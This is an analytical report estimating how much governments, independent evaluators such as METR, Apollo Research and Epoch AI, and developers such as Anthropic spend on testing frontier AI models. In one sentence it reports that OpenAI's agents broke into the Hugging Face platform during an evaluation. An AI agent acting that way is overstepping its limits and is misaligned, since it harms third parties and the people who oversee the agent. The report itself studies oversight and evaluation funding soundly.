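CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has a much smaller budget. For fiscal 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026, Congress directed NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. Congress also specified that "up to" $10 million should go toward expanding NIST's AI efforts through CAISI.

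The $55 million is a minimum for all of NIST's AI work, and most of it is not CAISI's. The $10 million for CAISI is a maximum, though people tend to leave that out when they repeat the figure. For example, an April 2026 letter to Congress from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups describes $10 million as "allocated" to CAISI. NIST may well have spent the full amount, but the original wording did not require it to.

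Congress also required agencies to submit spending plans within 45 days of the bill becoming law. Both chambers had passed it by mid-January. In mid-June, with less than four months of the fiscal year left, *NIST Budget Update*, a presentation by agency officials Gates and Szakal (2026), still listed NIST's fiscal 2026 plan as "under Executive Branch review".

IFP reports that CAISI also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for technology projects, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. Splitting the loan equally between the two years, which is an approximation, brings CAISI's fiscal 2026 budget to about $15 million, the total that IFP uses. The government made the loan mainly to build evaluation tools, test models and safeguards, and develop good practice. That purpose is narrower than CAISI's current duties, so most of the loan probably belongs in the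 narrow count.

The loan covered only two years, so it is not part of CAISI's permanent budget. If CAISI has to repay it from later appropriations, counting both the loan and the full later budgets would overstate what the centre can spend on testing.

These figures may also miss some federal spending on evaluation. IFP estimates that roughly 70% of the account that funds NIST's laboratories is flexible, so the agency's leaders could move money to CAISI without a new appropriation. Other departments may also run or fund tests that need their expertise, such as those involving nuclear or biological weapons.

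### The request for fiscal 2027

Sources differ on how much the president requested for CAISI in fiscal 2027. IFP gives $27 million, an $11 million base plus a $16 million increase. NIST's budget presentation gives $28.0 million, an $11.0 million base plus a $17.0 million increase. Normal rounding cannot account for the difference, and neither source explains it. IFP may have used an earlier document or defined the increase slightly differently. The $28 million figure is the better one to use because it comes from the agency's own budget office.

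The $11.0 million base also differs from the fiscal 2026 appropriation of up to $10 million, so growth figures need a stated starting point. The request is about 2.5 times NIST's base and 2.8 times the appropriation, but only 1.9 times the $15 million that includes the loan.

The request came in a presidential budget that would shrink the rest of NIST's laboratory work, cutting funding for the laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The House of Representatives' draft gave them slightly less, $725.4 million. Its $1 billion total for the wider account included $274.6 million for local projects chosen by members of Congress. The presentation does not list CAISI separately in the House figures, so it is unclear whether the House accepted the increase.

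In June 2026 the fiscal 2027 budget still had to pass both chambers. Indirect evidence suggests that CAISI had not received the increase by November. More than five weeks into the new financial year, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, put the centre's allocation at $10 million a year. The $28 million should stay in the table as a request until a figure for CAISI is enacted.

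The same story puts CAISI's allocation at about one-eighth of the annual budget of its British counterpart. That ratio is consistent with AISI's £60 million budget for 2026/27, which is about $80 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (£120 million to $161 million). With the older figure of £66 million, the ratio would be closer to one-ninth.

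The ratio leaves out the British increase and the American loan. If the £120 million covers three years, AISI's budget will rise to about $134 million a year, and CAISI's $10 million will be about one-thirteenth of that. In fiscal 2026, CAISI's $15 million, including the loan, was between a fifth and a sixth of AISI's $80 million. These ratios compare the budgets of whole institutes, which divide their money differently between testing, standards and other research.

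### CAISI stops publishing

An institute's budget is only the money going in. To judge what that money buys, outsiders need to know which models the institute tested, how thoroughly, and with what results. CAISI used to publish some of this information, but by November 2026 it had stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress had begun asking in August why it had suddenly stopped releasing reports on the safety of certain AI systems.

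Despite the halt, CAISI may still be testing and reporting to other parts of the government. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear this could lead to findings being altered or held back. Others thought closer ties to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money. The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about the centre.

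Since the halt, outsiders estimating testing capacity have had no count of published evaluations to compare with the budget. If CAISI had spent $15 million in a year and published ten evaluations, its total spending would have been $1.5 million per published evaluation. That measure is crude because the spending includes standards work and unpublished tests, but it could be compared from year to year. Without publications, outsiders could not tell whether a budget increase from $10 million to $28 million had nearly tripled the amount of testing or left it unchanged.

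AISI still publishes technical work, including a *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its publications do not correspond one-to-one with its tests, because some publications cover several models and others describe new methods.

### Other governments' institutes

Official figures are much harder to use for the other eight members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

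The European Union's AI Office enforces rules for general-purpose AI models as well as arranging tests, so its whole budget would be far too broad a measure of spending on testing. In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, including evaluations. That money counts towards the budgets of the organisations that win the contracts. The office's spending on its own testing staff and computing is unknown.

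In its 2024 budget, Canada announced C$50 million over five years for a safety institute, an average of C$10 million a year. The institute also funds outside research, so this average is an upper limit on what it spends on its own testing in a typical year. Actual spending in 2026 could be quite different.

The institutes of Japan, Singapore and South Korea are based in larger public bodies or universities. Using the host's budget would greatly overstate their spending, while using only project grants could leave out salaries that the host pays. A usable figure would need to cover the institute alone, for a stated year, with research grants listed separately. The table leaves these institutes blank because their spending is unknown.

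### Public money by year

Developers generally report by calendar year, so the government figures need converting to calendar years for comparison. Assuming even spending, AISI's budget for 2026 is a quarter of £69 million plus three-quarters of £60 million, or about £62 million ($84 million). CAISI adds $10 million, if its appropriation continued at the same rate after September, and about $4 million from the last nine months of the loan. The total is roughly $97 million.

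This total covers the two institutes' planned R&D and programme budgets, which include grants and work other than testing, so it is too high an estimate of spending on their own testing. It is incomplete as a worldwide total because it excludes the other eight members of the Network. It also excludes the additional £120 million, some of which could arrive before the end of the year.

In the table, "confidence" refers to how well the figure supports the stated scope. Dollar equivalents use the October 2026 exchange rate.

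| Institute | Year | Amount | Scope | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 2024/25 | Blank | No separate R&D figure | None |
| AISI | 2025/26 | £69.0 million ($93 million) | Revised R&D plan, including grants | High as a plan; outturn blank |
| AISI | 2026/27 | £60 million ($80 million) | Planned R&D budget before any new money | Medium |
| AISI, additional money | Period blank | £120 million in total ($161 million) | Testing, research and standards | High for the total; annual amount blank |
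| CAISI | Fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | Appropriation for all its work | High as a maximum; actual spending blank |
| CAISI, loan | Fiscal 2026 | About $5 million | Half of a two-year loan | Medium; assumes an even split |
| CAISI | Fiscal 2027 | $28 million requested | All its work | High as a request; enacted amount blank |
| EU AI Office | 2026 | Blank | Its own testing | None |
| Canada's institute | Five-year average | C$10 million | All its work, including outside research | Low for any single year |
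| Japan, Singapore and South Korea | 2026 | Blank | Each institute alone | None |
| Other members of the Network | 2026 | Blank | Any public testing body | None |

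## Estimating what independent evaluators spend

Outsiders have to estimate an independent evaluator's spending from several kinds of document, because no parliament votes on its budget. The most useful is Form 990, the tax return that American nonprofits file each year, because it gives total income and expenses. Audited accounts add details, such as money that donors have set aside for one project. British companies also file accounts. Small ones can leave out the profit and loss account, but they have to give their average number of employees. Many evaluators also list their funders, clients and staff on their websites.

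Whatever the document, the calculation is much the same:

evaluation spending = (total expenses − grants passed to other organisations) × share of the work that is evaluation

The share is usually a judgement. The expense figures are more reliable, but they are old because returns often take most of a year to appear. Epoch AI, for example, signed its 2024 return in November 2025.

### Money promised, raised and spent

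Nonprofits can raise far more in a year than they spend. METR raised $13.6 million in 2024 and spent $8.2 million. Epoch AI raised $10.3 million in 2025 and spent $5 million, according to its impact report (Epoch AI, 2026). Using money raised to estimate spending would give a figure about two-thirds too high for METR and about twice the actual amount for Epoch AI.

"Money raised" can mean either grants promised or cash received. Under American accounting rules, a charity records a grant as income when the donor makes an unconditional promise, even if the cash arrives in a later year. The difference is large in the *Consolidated Financial Statements & Independent Auditor's Report* (2025) of Rethink Priorities, a research charity that also managed the finances of Apollo Research and Epoch AI.

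| Rethink Priorities | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions recorded as income | $19.0 million | $18.0 million |
| Cash received from donors | $12.3 million | $24.9 million |
| Expenses | $14.3 million | $20.4 million |

Income fell slightly, cash doubled and spending rose by 42%. Only the last of these belongs in an estimate of evaluation spending.

Grant announcements are an even worse guide to annual spending. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, more than four times what Epoch spent in 2025, but doesn't give the number of years it covers. Spread evenly, the grant would come to $7.6 million a year over three years or $4.5 million a year over five.

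### METR

METR spent $8.2 million in 2024, according to its tax return, which is reproduced in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. Impala, a fundraising database, gives the same figures in *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC* but labels them 2025. Anyone who combined the two sources would wrongly conclude that METR's spending was the same in both years.

The true cost of METR's work in 2024 may have been slightly higher. Related organisations also paid six people listed on the return about $458,000 in total. METR grew out of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, which may have paid some of the early costs, since METR's own accounts appear to start from zero that year. The Alignment Research Center also gave METR a grant in 2024, so adding the two organisations' expenses would count that money twice.

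Most of METR's work is evaluation in the narrow sense, but it also employs policy staff and has helped developers design their safety policies. If 70% to 90% of its spending went to evaluation, it spent $5.8 million to $7.4 million on evaluation in 2024.

Developers paid for none of this spending. The return records no income from services, which fits METR's policy of not accepting money from AI companies. Barnes once wrote that METR was open to donations from some employees of AI laboratories, but according to METR's *Why donate?*, it can no longer accept donations from anyone who works at a frontier AI company.

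### Free model access

METR's cash spending doesn't include the value of its free access to developers' models. American charities generally don't count donated services as income on their tax returns, though their audited accounts may include them. If a charity records free access at list price, its income and expenses both rise by that amount, even though no cash was paid.

Some charities disclose the value of non-cash donations separately. MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, lists free access to OpenAI's products in its *Financial Transparency* at an estimated $120,000.

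For METR the value could be much larger. Staff did not notice the theft of March 2026 at first, so it gives a rough idea of the scale of METR's ordinary use. A full year at the thief's rate of $600,000 every three weeks would cost $10.4 million at list price, more than METR's cash spending in 2024. METR's ordinary use may be well below the thief's, but even a quarter of that rate would be worth $2.6 million a year.

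An evaluator's expenses already include the computing it buys. For example, Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $600,000 for computing in July 2026, which will count as an expense when Epoch AI spends it.

### Apollo Research

Apollo Research's spending is harder to estimate because it did not have its own accounts until recently. It was a project of Rethink Priorities, its fiscal sponsor (a registered charity that receives and manages money for a project). A fiscal sponsor's accounts include the project's income and expenses but do not necessarily show them separately.

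Two published figures for Apollo show funding from donors rather than its budget. Rethink Priorities held $1.9 million in unspent donations for Apollo at the end of 2024. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research general support* records a grant of $2.2 million.

Apollo's direct costs in 2024 were probably below $3.5 million, not counting its sponsor's overheads or anything Apollo spent through another organisation. Siviq, a site that summarises nonprofits' tax returns, reproduces a statement by Rethink Priorities that the ten projects it supported in 2024, including Apollo and Epoch AI, had total direct costs of $6.4 million. Epoch's spending grew by 70% to $5 million in 2025, so it must have been about $2.9 million in 2024. That leaves roughly $3.5 million for Apollo and eight smaller projects.

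In November 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated METR's budget at $5 million a year and Apollo's at $15 million. These figures would fit the organizations' accounts better if they were swapped. METR had already spent $8.2 million in 2024, and Apollo would have had to grow more than fourfold to reach $15 million.

Apollo's spending has probably risen since then, but the organization has also changed its structure. In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose as well as shareholders. Such a company does not file a Form 990. It had raised money from investors to build products, starting with tools that monitor AI coding agents, and it bought intellectual property from the old nonprofit. That purchase paid for no testing, since it only moved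 money between two parts of the same enterprise. Product development does not count as evaluation, although research on monitoring could go into the broad count. Apollo also does governance work, and Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes plans to hire policy and national security staff as well as researchers. A reasonable guess is that half to two-thirds of its spending goes on evaluation.

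Developers probably provide some of Apollo Research's income. Apollo says it ran evaluations for all the major laboratories in 2025, and its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be "fairly compensated for their work". Philanthropists still fund Apollo's governance work and some of its research.

### Separating Epoch AI's evaluations from its other research

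Epoch AI's own return for 2024, summarised in Siviq's *Epoch Artificial Intelligence Inc*, gives expenses of only $84,231, because nearly all the work was still in its sponsor's accounts. In the same year, the sponsor recorded a $3.1 million grant to the newly independent Epoch, most of which it had not yet paid. Adding the sponsor's 2024 expenses to Epoch's later spending would count the grant twice.

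The $5 million that Epoch spent in 2025 is a much better figure, but it covers databases, economic modelling and a newsletter as well as evaluations. Epoch's list of paid work helps to separate the evaluations from the rest, though it gives clients and years without prices.

| Client | Evaluation work | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Model evaluations (2025); testing a mathematics system (2026) | Joint report (2024/25) |
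| OpenAI | Building the FrontierMath benchmark (2024/25); auditing its data and building a verifier (2026) | None listed |
| xAI | Model evaluations (2025) | None listed |
| Anthropic | Small benchmark pilot (2024) | None listed |
| METR | Building a software benchmark (2025) | None listed |
| Blitzy, a software company | Software engineering evaluations (2025) | None listed |
| EU AI Office | Unclear | Technical consultations (2026) |
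| Six other clients, including investors and the UK government | None listed | Reports, data and consultations (2024–2026) |

Twelve of the entries cover at least part of 2025, and five of those (42%) are evaluation work. But this count wrongly gives a short consultation the same weight as a large benchmark. Evaluation's share of spending could be higher, because benchmarks can take a lot of work. For the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch commissioned 50 research-level problems from mathematicians and had experts test them at a symposium. The share could also be lower, because donors pay for most of Epoch's work, and its 38 short data analyses and 40 newsletter issues in 2025 were mostly about other subjects.

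An estimate of 25% to 50% of Epoch's spending seems fair, or $1.25 million to $2.5 million for evaluations in 2025. Staff time would be a better basis for the estimate than the number of projects. If six of Epoch's 21 full-time staff had worked on evaluations, their share would have been about $1.4 million, before any extra for the mathematicians' fees.

Epoch's fees would not reliably measure the cost of its evaluations, even if it published them. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants do and uses any profit to subsidise its public research, so a fee may exceed the cost of the work. The benchmark that METR paid for counts as Epoch's spending, not METR's.

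### Estimating a budget from the number of staff

Sometimes the only public information is a list of staff. Multiplying the headcount by an all-in annual cost per person, which covers salary, benefits, facilities and other overheads, gives a rough budget. For example, 40 staff at $300,000 each would cost $12 million a year, excluding computing costs.

Epoch AI's accounts can be used to test the method. At the assumed $300,000 per person, a staff of 21 would have spent $6.3 million in 2025, about a quarter more than the $5 million Epoch actually spent. Its actual spending, which includes computing and outside experts, was $238,000 per person. But Epoch was growing quickly, and 21 was probably its headcount near the end of the year. If it averaged 17 staff over the year, it spent $294,000 per person, close to the assumed amount.

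The method does much worse on the ten projects that Rethink Priorities supported in 2024. They had 39 staff at the end of the year, so at $300,000 each it predicts $11.7 million, nearly twice their direct costs of $6.4 million. Some of those projects work on insect welfare or career advice and probably pay less than AI evaluators do, and the $6.4 million leaves out the sponsor's overheads. Still, $300,000 per person is clearly too high for some nonprofits.

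Advertised salaries can help to produce a better estimate of spending per person. Apollo Research's advertisement for an *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* lists a salary of £100,000 to £200,000, or about $135,000 to $270,000. METR's total spending in 2024 was about twice its salary bill, and Rethink Priorities' was 1.6 times its salary bill, excluding grants to others. Applying those ratios to the middle of Apollo's range gives $330,000 to $410,000 per person, though this includes computing and other purchases as well as overheads.

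METR now lists 25 technical and seven operations staff, plus leaders and policy staff. If it employs about 40 people in total, it would spend $12 million in 2026 at $300,000 per person, or $16 million at $400,000. The higher cost is plausible because METR competes for researchers against AI companies, whose pay Barnes describes as "skyrocketing".

### Commercial testers and universities

Irregular, Gray Swan and EquiStamp are companies, so they do not file the public returns that show METR's spending. News of an investment in one of them would show how much it raised rather than how much it spent. Revenue would be closer to spending, but it includes profit and may come partly from security products for ordinary businesses. The best figure would be what they spend each year on testing frontier models.

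Headcount can be used to estimate what independent evaluators spend, but it misses large purchases, such as the software flaws that EquiStamp might need for its cybersecurity benchmark. Developers are among the customers of evaluation companies, so their fees could be counted twice. The overlap extends beyond companies, since *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* finds that developers fund some of the outside organisations that help evaluate them.

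University teams build many benchmarks without a dedicated evaluation budget. A professor's salary comes from the university, a doctoral student's comes from a grant for something else, and other contributors may be unpaid. The paid time is still a cost of evaluation, even though no funder labelled it that way. In a hypothetical case, 30 teams that each used two person-years at $100,000 per person-year would cost $6 million. Unpaid work, like free model access, belongs in a separate column because nobody spent money on it.

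### A low and a high total

Several other nonprofits also test frontier models. RAND, an American research institute, received $10 million over three years for Canary, a project to develop and run AI evaluations, according to Longterm Wiki (2026), which copies the funder's records. The wiki also lists $28.7 million over three years for FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, but much of that is for other research. FAR.AI charges developers for its services to avoid subsidising them, according to *We are committed to transparency*. Palisade Research is smaller and reported total expenses of $1.5 million in a return summarised by Siviq.

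The table gives low and high estimates of evaluation spending in 2026, using the narrow count and leaving out free model access.

| Evaluators | Low | High | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | $5.8 million | $14.4 million | 70% of 2024 spending; 90% of $16 million |
| Apollo Research | $1.8 million | $10.0 million | Half of the 2024 ceiling; two-thirds of $15 million |
| Epoch AI | $1.3 million | $4.3 million | 25% of 2025 spending; half of $8.5 million, if spending grew 70% again |
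| RAND, FAR.AI and Palisade | $3.3 million | $9.6 million | One year of RAND's grant alone; the same plus half of FAR.AI's yearly grant and all of Palisade's expenses |
| Irregular, Gray Swan and EquiStamp | Left out | $18.0 million | 60 evaluation staff between them at $300,000 |
| University teams | Left out | $6.0 million | The invented example above |
| **Total** | **$12 million** | **$62 million** | |

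The low total is almost certainly too low, because it uses old figures for growing organisations and leaves out companies that do a lot of testing. The high total depends heavily on guesses. The largest guess, that the commercial testers have 60 staff, accounts for $18 million of the $50 million gap between the two totals. Halving that number would lower the high total to $53 million. The next largest guesses are METR's growth since 2024 and Apollo's growth, each worth more than $8 million. METR's return for 2025 would greatly reduce the uncertainty about its growth.

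## Estimating what developers spend on testing their own models

Developers' own testing is probably the largest part of evaluation spending, and outsiders know less about it than about any other part. Public institutes have budgets and nonprofits file tax returns, but a developer has little reason to record testing as a separate cost. Training teams, safety teams and contractors each do some of the testing, using the same pool of chips as the developer's other work.

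Developers do much of this testing before the model is finished. During training, they save copies of the model, known as checkpoints, and test them to see whether the training is working. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes how developers adjust their training strategies in response to benchmark results. If a developer saves 45 checkpoints over a three-month run and tests each one on 20 benchmarks, that makes 900 rounds of testing, of which the system card might report only the 20 on the final model.

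Developers also use many of the same tasks and graders to measure progress, train models and check safety, so even they might struggle to separate the cost of testing from their other spending.

Developers test some models that they never release. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report included results for an unreleased model called Model 2. According to the blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for the company's own researchers, compared with 50.3% for the released Mythos 5. An unreleased model may have no system card, so a count based on system cards can miss the testing done on it.

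The number of evaluation runs Anthropic has reviewed gives a hint of the scale of this spending. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents, according to the newsletter The Signal. At hypothetical prices of $10 to $500 a run, those runs would have cost between about $1.4 million and $71 million. Anthropic may have made many other runs that it did not review.

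Outside evaluators can do little to help estimate what developers spend on testing, because most have not had access to developers' live internal systems (*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with its rules. Such an audit could confirm that a developer ran the tests it promised without revealing what they cost.

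### What 75 system cards can and can't show

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* is still the best evidence on who does the testing. The researchers matched each of the 519 evaluations in the 75 system cards to the organisation that ran it, and then to that organisation's funders. Roughly 353 evaluations (68%) were internal, and 166 involved someone outside the developer.

There were few outside evaluators, and the same ones appeared in several developers' cards. Their funding came from a few philanthropic, corporate and government sources more often than expected by chance.

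The study counts evaluations because system cards report evaluations but not their costs, which vary enormously. OpenAI's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), distinguishes "scalable evaluations" from "deep dives", which can include red-teaming by human experts or a laboratory biology study. A laboratory study that takes months and an automated test that takes an afternoon may each count as one evaluation.

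Internal testing's share of spending could be far from 68%. It would be about 96% if the average internal evaluation cost ten times as much as the average outside one, and about 18% if the reverse were true.

The true share is probably above 68%. Most testing of checkpoints and unreleased models never reaches a system card, and nearly all of it must be internal. Developers also have more reason to mention an outside test, which makes a card more credible, than another of their own runs of a coding benchmark. The main reason the share could be lower is that developers may send some of their most expensive tests to outsiders. OpenAI's list of deep dives includes "resource-intensive third party evaluations", though the company commits to using third parties only when they are available and it is feasible.

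### Anthropic's figures for one week in July

The closest thing to a developer's own figure for testing spending is in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on September 17, 2026. It measures how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates computing. Anthropic included computing allocation partly because computing is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

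Safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's R&D compute between July 13 and July 20, and AI-driven research and development used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). These categories may overlap because an AI agent can work on safety, so adding the two figures could count some compute twice.

Neither percentage measures the share that goes to evaluation. Safety work can include training experiments and research on how models work internally, which the narrow count leaves out. A team that tests checkpoints to improve a model's coding is running planned tests of what the model can do, but the company would have little reason to call that safety work. So 6% could be too high or too low as an estimate of evaluation, and outsiders can't tell which.

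A single week can also be unrepresentative. Suppose a company uses 100 units of R&D compute a week, six of them for safety. If it then starts a large training run that uses another 50 units, safety's share falls to 4%, even though the safety teams have as much compute as before. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations monitor measures like these, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Regular figures would at least show whether the July week was typical.

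Converting the percentage to dollars requires Anthropic's total spending on R&D compute, which the company's share offering has made easier to estimate. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing required before a company sells shares to the American public, is dated October 26. Citing the filing, Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Most of this went to R&D, and less than a third is estimated to have gone to serving customers.

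If two-thirds went to R&D, the total was about $5.9 billion in six months. The 40% R&D share, the lower of the two assumed earlier for January to September, was therefore too low for the first half of the year. It may still be right for the second half, because Anthropic's revenue was larger in the third quarter than in the previous two combined. If the July week was representative, safety work would have used about $360 million of computing in six months, or 6% of the $5.9 billion.

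The filing also allows a rough estimate of the company's total costs. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report in The Register that Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of the year. Its operating costs were therefore about $17 billion, a little over half of which was for computing. Adding the net loss of $80.7 billion to revenue would instead give a misleading total of $97 billion, because $72.4 billion of that loss was an accounting adjustment tied to the company's rising valuation.

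The roughly $8 billion in non-computing costs includes pay for all staff, including the people who test models. Company accounts usually have a line for research and development, which combines salaries and computing for all kinds of research. That figure would be a good denominator for calculating evaluation's share of spending, but like the total, it doesn't show how much went to evaluation. For example, Epoch AI sorts the costs in MiniMax's and Z.ai's listing documents into R&D compute, computing for customers, staff and other costs, and testing could fall under at least three of the four.

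### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

There seem to be no comparable figures for the other two large Western developers. For OpenAI, the most detailed breakdown is still Denain and Wu's for 2024. Testing must be included in the $4.5 billion of R&D compute that did not go to final training runs, except for any testing done as part of those runs.

More recent figures for OpenAI are all totals. The company's costs in 2025 were $34 billion, and close to half of that went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing, according to leaked accounts described in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. This roughly agrees with Epoch AI's statement that the $50 billion OpenAI plans to spend on computing in 2026 is about triple its 2025 budget, since both imply about $17 billion in 2025. The agreement makes the total more credible, but neither source shows how much went to testing. For Google DeepMind,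 even the total amount of computing is uncertain by a factor of two and a half.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a new safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years for research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024, the team's two leaders left and OpenAI disbanded the team. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never provided anything close to the promised amount and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

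The 20% was for alignment research, only part of which is evaluation, though people still sometimes cite it as a safety budget or even a testing budget. It was also a share of a fixed amount of computing. A company that has secured 100 units of computing might promise 20 of them over four years and supply five each year. If it uses 100 units in total in the first year and triples its use each year after that, the promised computing falls from 5% of the total in the first year to about 0.2% in the fourth, even though the company has kept its promise.

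### Logging computing by purpose

People who want to slow AI development have proposed a more detailed way of reporting computing. Without it, nobody could check a company's promise to use less computing to make its models more capable. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposed that companies regularly report their computing by purpose and that outside auditors check the reports. A week later, Dean and Larsen (2026) published a design for such a system in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*.

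Their scheme starts with a database of every job that runs on the company's chips. Each entry records the chip-hours, the type of chip and the time. Entries for research jobs also include the owner, code and datasets, while entries for jobs that run an existing model include the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training. The company then converts the chip-hours to a common unit, such as H100-hours, and AI and human reviewers sort the jobs by purpose. The company publishes the percentage of computing used for each purpose, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor verifies the figures.

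Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with an imaginary company. It uses 64% of its computing to make models more capable and 4% for other R&D. Another 19% goes to serving customers, and 2% to customer use that later feeds into training. Misuse filters take 4%, and 7% is idle.

Dean and Larsen count evaluation as "internal inference", a category for running models for the company's own purposes that also includes coding agents and the attempts models make during reinforcement learning. They then divide internal inference by whether it makes models more capable. Any job that does counts as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. A test that guides training would therefore fall in the 64%, while a test for bioweapons knowledge might fall in the 4%. One entry in their sample log lists an evaluation script and a set of reinforcement-learning tasks in the same 12,400-hour research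 job.

*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) accepts that the boundary is fuzzy and prefers to count too much work as capabilities rather than too little. It also treats activities that need little computing as negligible. These choices make sense for slowing AI down, where the main danger is that a company hides capabilities work under another name. But ignoring activities that need little computing would be a bad rule for measuring evaluation, because some of the most valuable testing consists of experts reading what a model did.

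Still, adding just one field that records whether a job is a planned test would make the log useful here. The invented log below lists ten jobs that used a total of one million chip-hours, all on the same type of chip.

| Job | Chip-hours | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1. First stage of training a new model | 500,000 | Development |
| 2. Small-scale training experiments | 180,000 | Development |
| 3. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks | 120,000 | Development |
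| 4. Generating synthetic data | 80,000 | Development |
| 5. Coding agents for staff | 45,000 | Development |
| 6. Coding benchmarks on 40 checkpoints | 40,000 | Development |
| 7. Training a filter for dangerous requests | 15,000 | Safeguards |
| 8. Tests of biological knowledge | 8,000 | Evaluation |
| 9. Tests of hacking ability | 7,000 | Evaluation |
| 10. Automated red-teaming | 5,000 | Evaluation |

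Evaluation takes 20,000 of the million chip-hours, or 2%. If someone changes the label on job 6 from development to evaluation, the evaluation total rises to 60,000 and the share to 6%, even though the company has run no extra tests.

Job 6 can reasonably be classed as either evaluation or capabilities work. The narrow count includes it because it consists of planned tests of what a model can do. Dean and Larsen's rule would class it as capabilities work because the company is using the results to build a better coding model. If the company also trained on some of the attempts, only the testing share would belong in the narrow count. If a quarter of the runs were used only for testing, job 6 would add 10,000 hours to that count and the evaluation share would be 3%.

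A company that wanted to look careful would have a reason to choose the highest of these numbers. Dean and Larsen's proposals for checking the reports would help. They want each report to describe about 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to be picked. An auditor could ask for the same kind of sample from the jobs labelled as evaluation. Dean and Larsen also think stronger auditing could limit errors to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all computing, it may be good enough for a category that takes up 64%, but it would be three times the entire evaluation share in the log above.

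A log of chip-hours also leaves out staff costs. At $2 per chip-hour, the computing for jobs 8 to 10 would cost $40,000. Employing one specialist for a year to design those tests and read the results would cost $300,000 all-in, more than seven times as much.

### A range for one developer

Anthropic is the best developer to use for an estimate because it has published the most. Based on the figures above, its R&D compute for 2026 comes to about $14 billion to $18 billion. It spent about $5.9 billion in the first half. The second half adds $7.9 billion to $11.9 billion, assuming that computing costs $9.9 billion in the fourth quarter, the same as in the third, and that 40% to 60% of second-half computing goes to R&D.

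The share of this that goes to planned tests is a guess. The high estimate uses 6%, the reported share for safety work. Much safety work is not testing, but 6% could still be right because tests of checkpoints may fall outside the safety category. If those tests are very extensive, the share could be even higher. The low estimate uses 0.5%, which would be right if one-twelfth of the safety computing went to tests and the company counted almost nothing else as evaluation.

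The staff numbers are also placeholders for a proper count of evaluation staff. The last cost in the table covers purchased test materials and outside experts who work under Anthropic's direction, but not fees to independent evaluators.

| Anthropic, 2026 | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | $14 billion | $18 billion |
| Share used for planned tests | 0.5% | 6% |
| Computing for tests | $70 million | $1,080 million |
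| Evaluation staff | $25 million (50 people at $500,000) | $300 million (300 people at $1 million) |
| Outside experts and materials | $5 million | $50 million |
| **Total** | **$100 million** | **$1,430 million** |

Staff costs in this table equal 36% of spending on computing for tests in the low case and 28% in the high case. Total staff costs at MiniMax and Z.ai were 34% and 39% of R&D compute spending in the periods that Epoch AI examined. Testing probably needs more people per dollar of computing than training does, so the staff figures in this table may be too low.

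A range of $100 million to $1.4 billion is too wide for most purposes, but it supports the view that internal testing is the largest part of total evaluation spending. Even the low estimate, for Anthropic alone, is slightly more than the $97 million that AISI and CAISI together plan to spend on all their work in 2026, and well above the high estimate of $62 million for independent evaluators. Anthropic could be spending less than $100 million, but only if its testing uses a tiny part of its computing or it defines evaluation very narrowly.

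The next table shows how much the range would shrink if Anthropic published one figure and everything else stayed as uncertain as before. The values in the first column are examples.

| Figure published | Range for total evaluation spending | Gap between low and high |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million to $1,430 million | $1,330 million |
| R&D compute was $16 billion | $110 million to $1,310 million | $1,200 million |
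| Evaluation staff cost $100 million | $175 million to $1,230 million | $1,055 million |
| Planned tests used 2% of R&D compute | $310 million to $710 million | $400 million |

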